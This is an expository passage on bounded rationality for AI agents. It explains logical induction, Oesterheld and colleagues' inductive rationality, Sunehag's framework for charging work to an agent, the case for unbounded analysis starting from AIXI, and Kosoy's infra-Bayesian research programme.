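An agent can use the same reasoning to bet on a distant digit of π. Suppose a reasoner sets prices for shares that each pay \$1 if a particular digit is a 7. Each new share is for a more distant digit, and no efficient method can predict which digits are 7s. If the reasoner keeps setting the price at 30 cents, a trader can sell one share at a time, waiting for each digit to be settled before selling the next. After 1,000 sales, the trader has received \$300 and paid out about \$100. If the price is 5 cents, the trader buys instead. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of new shares approach 10 cents. The agent should then buy a share offered at 5 cents but not one offered at 20. Once someone calculates a particular digit, the price of its share moves to 0 or \$1.

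The reasoner can also assign high probabilities to theorems before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program lists a series of theorems, and the first takes 1 day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100 and so on. After some point in the series, the reasoner gives the $n$-th theorem a probability near 1 by day $n$, even though proving it may take much longer.

Some statements refer to their own market price, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If traders could buy this statement whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

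"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm for setting the prices. It goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding one each day to a combined trader and keeping each within a fixed budget. The trader at position $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. On day $n$, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Its total gain therefore stays below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or \$1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

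The algorithm is computable, and in the limit its beliefs about a sequence of bits are at least as good as Solomonoff's universal prior, up to a constant factor. But only the traders have a time limit. The reasoner faces no penalty for using computation and has more of it every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time abysmal. According to Wyeth, the best proposals of this type beat all polynomial-time methods but take exponential time themselves.

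Nobody can calculate in general how long to wait for a good answer, just as nobody can calculate AIXI's choices. A formula for the waiting time would let us determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do.

Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved, but it doesn't determine which of them to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to make their reasoner concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example. The reasoner also finds new theories only by trying every efficient method of detecting patterns.

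### Hypotheses that keep their promises

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies a similar idea to an agent that faces one decision after another. Here a hypothesis recommends choices and predicts the rewards for following them. The paper calls an agent rational if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows the ones whose predictions of high reward come true.

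Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure 0.2 or a ticket that pays 1 if a new distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.3 on average. After 1,000 tests, the agent has received about 100 instead of the promised 300, so it stops following that hypothesis and takes the sure payment. If the sure payment falls to 0.05, a hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.1 on average will be accurate. If an efficient program could predict the digits, a hypothesis based on it could promise 1 on the winning tickets, and the agent would learn to follow that hypothesis.

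Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents of this kind learn to value such tickets at their average reward, whether the outcome is truly random or only looks random to an efficient program. The agent doesn't have to give any probability to the true world, since it only compares promises with results. This helps in games, where the other players may be predicting the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem that describes the strategies these agents can converge to in such games. Folk theorems in game theory usually rule out few outcomes.

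The agent must still run each hypothesis to test it. There are infinitely many, so it can only take them on gradually and may reach a good one very late. The theory limits which hypotheses qualify but doesn't penalize the agent for each calculation, so it gives no rule for when a further test isn't worth the computation. Testing every hypothesis infinitely often is also dangerous in a world with traps, as it was for the asymptotically optimal agents.

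### Charging for each step

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, counts the work directly. The framework starts with a system, such as a chess engine with its opening book, and asks for the least work it needs to reach a given level of performance when it receives a hint of at most $\lambda$ symbols:

$$w(\lambda)=\min\{\text{work with hint }p:\ |p|\le\lambda\text{ and the result reaches the required level}\}.$$

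In Sunehag's sense, the system knows how to do a task if $w(\lambda)$ is within its budget. This makes Aaronson's observation about prime factors precise, because the same system can know an answer with one budget and not with a smaller one. A system's grasp of a task, in Sunehag's terms, is the levels it can reach with each amount of work. A system with a poor grasp may still succeed by "grind", which takes a lot of work.

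Suppose a program accepts exactly one string of 20 bits, a row of ones, and the system tries all the strings in order. It needs $2^{20}$ tests, or about a million, without a hint, and 1,024 if it knows the first 10 bits. With a budget of 1,000 tests, it needs an 11-bit hint. Yet the answer has a short description, because "the string that this program accepts" identifies it to anyone who has the program. AIXI's prior depends only on the length of a description, so it doesn't distinguish an answer that is easy to find from one that takes a million tests.

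A short program can also save work without storing any past results. Take a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, every cell becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Simulating 1,024 steps to find the value of one cell takes 524,800 updates. But after two steps, the middle cell's contributions cancel, so each cell is the sum of its original value and the original value two places to its right. The same pattern holds after 4, 8, 16 and every further power of two, with the distance equal to the number of steps. A short program can therefore find the cell's value after 1,024 steps by adding its original value to the one 1,024 places to its right.

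Sunehag writes that AIXI leaves out the savings from doing work once and reusing the results. A limited agent has to decide which results are worth keeping. The framework compares complete plans over a series of future tasks by four requirements: the information the agent is given, the work of building tools, the work of doing tasks and maintaining tools, and storage. For example, a tool that takes 100 units of work to build, saves 5 units on each task and needs 1 unit of maintenance per task recovers the work of building it after 25 tasks. A tool that saves one unit only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on saves 10 units over the first 1,000 tasks, so maintaining it for that long isn't worthwhile if the upkeep is more than 0.01 units per task.

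Losing something and rebuilding it sometimes takes less work than maintaining it. If maintenance takes 2 units of work per task, and an unmaintained tool has a 5 percent chance of breaking on each task and takes 30 units to restore, the expected repair work is 1.5 units per task. The same comparison applies to using a calculator, which saves work on each sum but takes some work to find, learn and operate.

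For an agent that samples its answers at random, such as a language model, Sunehag compares the work needed to succeed with a given probability. If each attempt takes the same amount of work and succeeds 10 percent of the time, the agent needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. With a 40 percent success rate, it needs 5. Two models that can produce the same answers may therefore need very different amounts of work.

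Sunehag also proves that a finite search can find useful shortcuts. The search tries every routine up to a chosen length on a set of training tasks. It alternates each routine with a slow method that is certain to solve the task, so a routine that never stops can't block the search. The routine with the lowest total work, counting the switching and checking, does at least as well on those tasks as the slow method alone. But there are about 2 billion routines of up to 30 bits, and the search has to run all of them on every training task. The selected routine may also save no work on new tasks.

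The framework counts the work of deciding what to build among the resources a plan uses, so in principle it leaves nothing out. However, it doesn't provide an efficient way to find the best plan, and someone has to choose how to weigh storage against work. For now, it is more useful for comparing agents than for building them.

Achille and Soatto (2025) similarly describe learning as a way to reduce the time that new tasks take. For tasks whose answers a checker can verify, they find that the best possible speed-up is closely related to how much algorithmic information the new task shares with the training data. A prior chosen only to predict well may miss much of this speed-up.

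### The case for starting with unlimited computation

None of these models would much help someone who doesn't know what the agent should be computing. Yudkowsky (2015) calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". Physics students begin with perfect spheres because they need to understand the simple object before they can understand more complicated ones.

*unbounded analysis*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, argues that someone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less, and uses the history of computer chess as an example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, hid a human player. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess move doesn't. In 1950, Claude Shannon described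 a program that could play perfectly on an enormous computer by searching every line of play. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Shannon's solution was useless in practice, but it showed what the machine had to do, which Poe hadn't understood.

The entry also warns that an unbounded solution can leave out what made the problem difficult. For example, if an agent judges a planned successor by simulating it exactly, the successor has to be smaller than the agent, so we learn nothing about how an agent could trust a successor more capable than itself. The remedy is to state what the solution left out and add it as a new requirement. For AIXI, one such requirement is that thinking takes time and computing resources.

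Simply subtracting a penalty for thinking from AIXI's formula wouldn't meet it. The entry describes a similar mistake, in which a designer adds a term for all the harm that damage to the agent's hardware would do but can't say how to calculate it. An agent that had to find the exact penalty and benefit of each thought before thinking it would face the regress again.

Unlimited computation could still solve one version of the problem. A designer who had it could take a machine of fixed size, try every program that fits on it, and select the one with the highest average reward over all computable worlds. This combines AIXI's prior with bounded optimality. The agent's own computation is still limited, so its program must handle when to stop computing and what to store. But the existence of a best program gives little indication of what it would look like.

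Hutter treats AIXI as an upper bound, which doesn't require it to specify how a limited agent should think. No agent can get a higher average reward over the same worlds with the same prior. In the lever example, the bound is 0.8 regardless of how much thinking reduces the reward. If thinking reduces it by 0.10, the best a limited agent can get is 0.70, so an agent that gets 0.60 falls 0.10 short. If thinking reduces it by 0.25, the best possible is 0.60, and the same agent is doing as well as its machine allows. The agent is 0.20 below AIXI in both cases. That gap is the most that extra computation could add, but it doesn't show whether the agent is using its present computation well.

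### From AIXI to agents that can learn in time

Vanessa Kosoy leads a research programme that starts from AIXI and treats limits on computation as the first of its problems. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that provably learn to act well and can do so in a reasonable time. She thinks putting time limits on the programs in Solomonoff's prior isn't enough, because it usually leads to agents that are computable but still far too slow.

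Efficient methods exist for worlds with few possible states, but a world of 20 objects that can each be in 10 conditions already has $10^{20}$ states. Kosoy therefore looks for languages that build a description of the world from simpler parts, such as separate places or processes on different time scales, so that planning time depends on the length of the description instead of the number of states. In one candidate language, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in that length, but the language allows only two ways of combining parts. One puts parts that don't affect each other side by side, and the other arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales.

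A prior that an agent can compute with will almost never contain the true world. Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe only some features of the world. The agent then plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. If the left lever gives an average reward of 0.5 and the right one gives somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, the agent pulls the left one. The agent gives up some reward in return for a guarantee that doesn't require it to know everything about the world.

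Kosoy's programme has not yet produced a general agent that is both efficient and provably good, and in 2023 she expected that most of the work was still ahead. One obstacle is traps, where a mistake can be permanent. They can make finding the exact best plan intractable, even with only a few deterministic hypotheses with few states each.

In July 2025, Wyeth, who describes himself as an AIXI enthusiast, gave up on a more direct approach, which was to design a version of AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner. He found AIXI's computing power too great for the arrangement to be interesting. An agent that can calculate anything instantly has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so a theory of that agent can't explain when to use one. He still thinks that studying approximations of AIXI might help, and he finds Kosoy's approach more promising the more he looks into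 it. His reservation about Kosoy's approach is that it involves inventing particular algorithms with good properties, and a superintelligent machine might have found better ones.

MC-AIXI supports his point about approximations. It can sample only some possible futures, so its designers had to decide which one it should sample next and when it should stop. AIXI's definition gave them no guidance on either decision.
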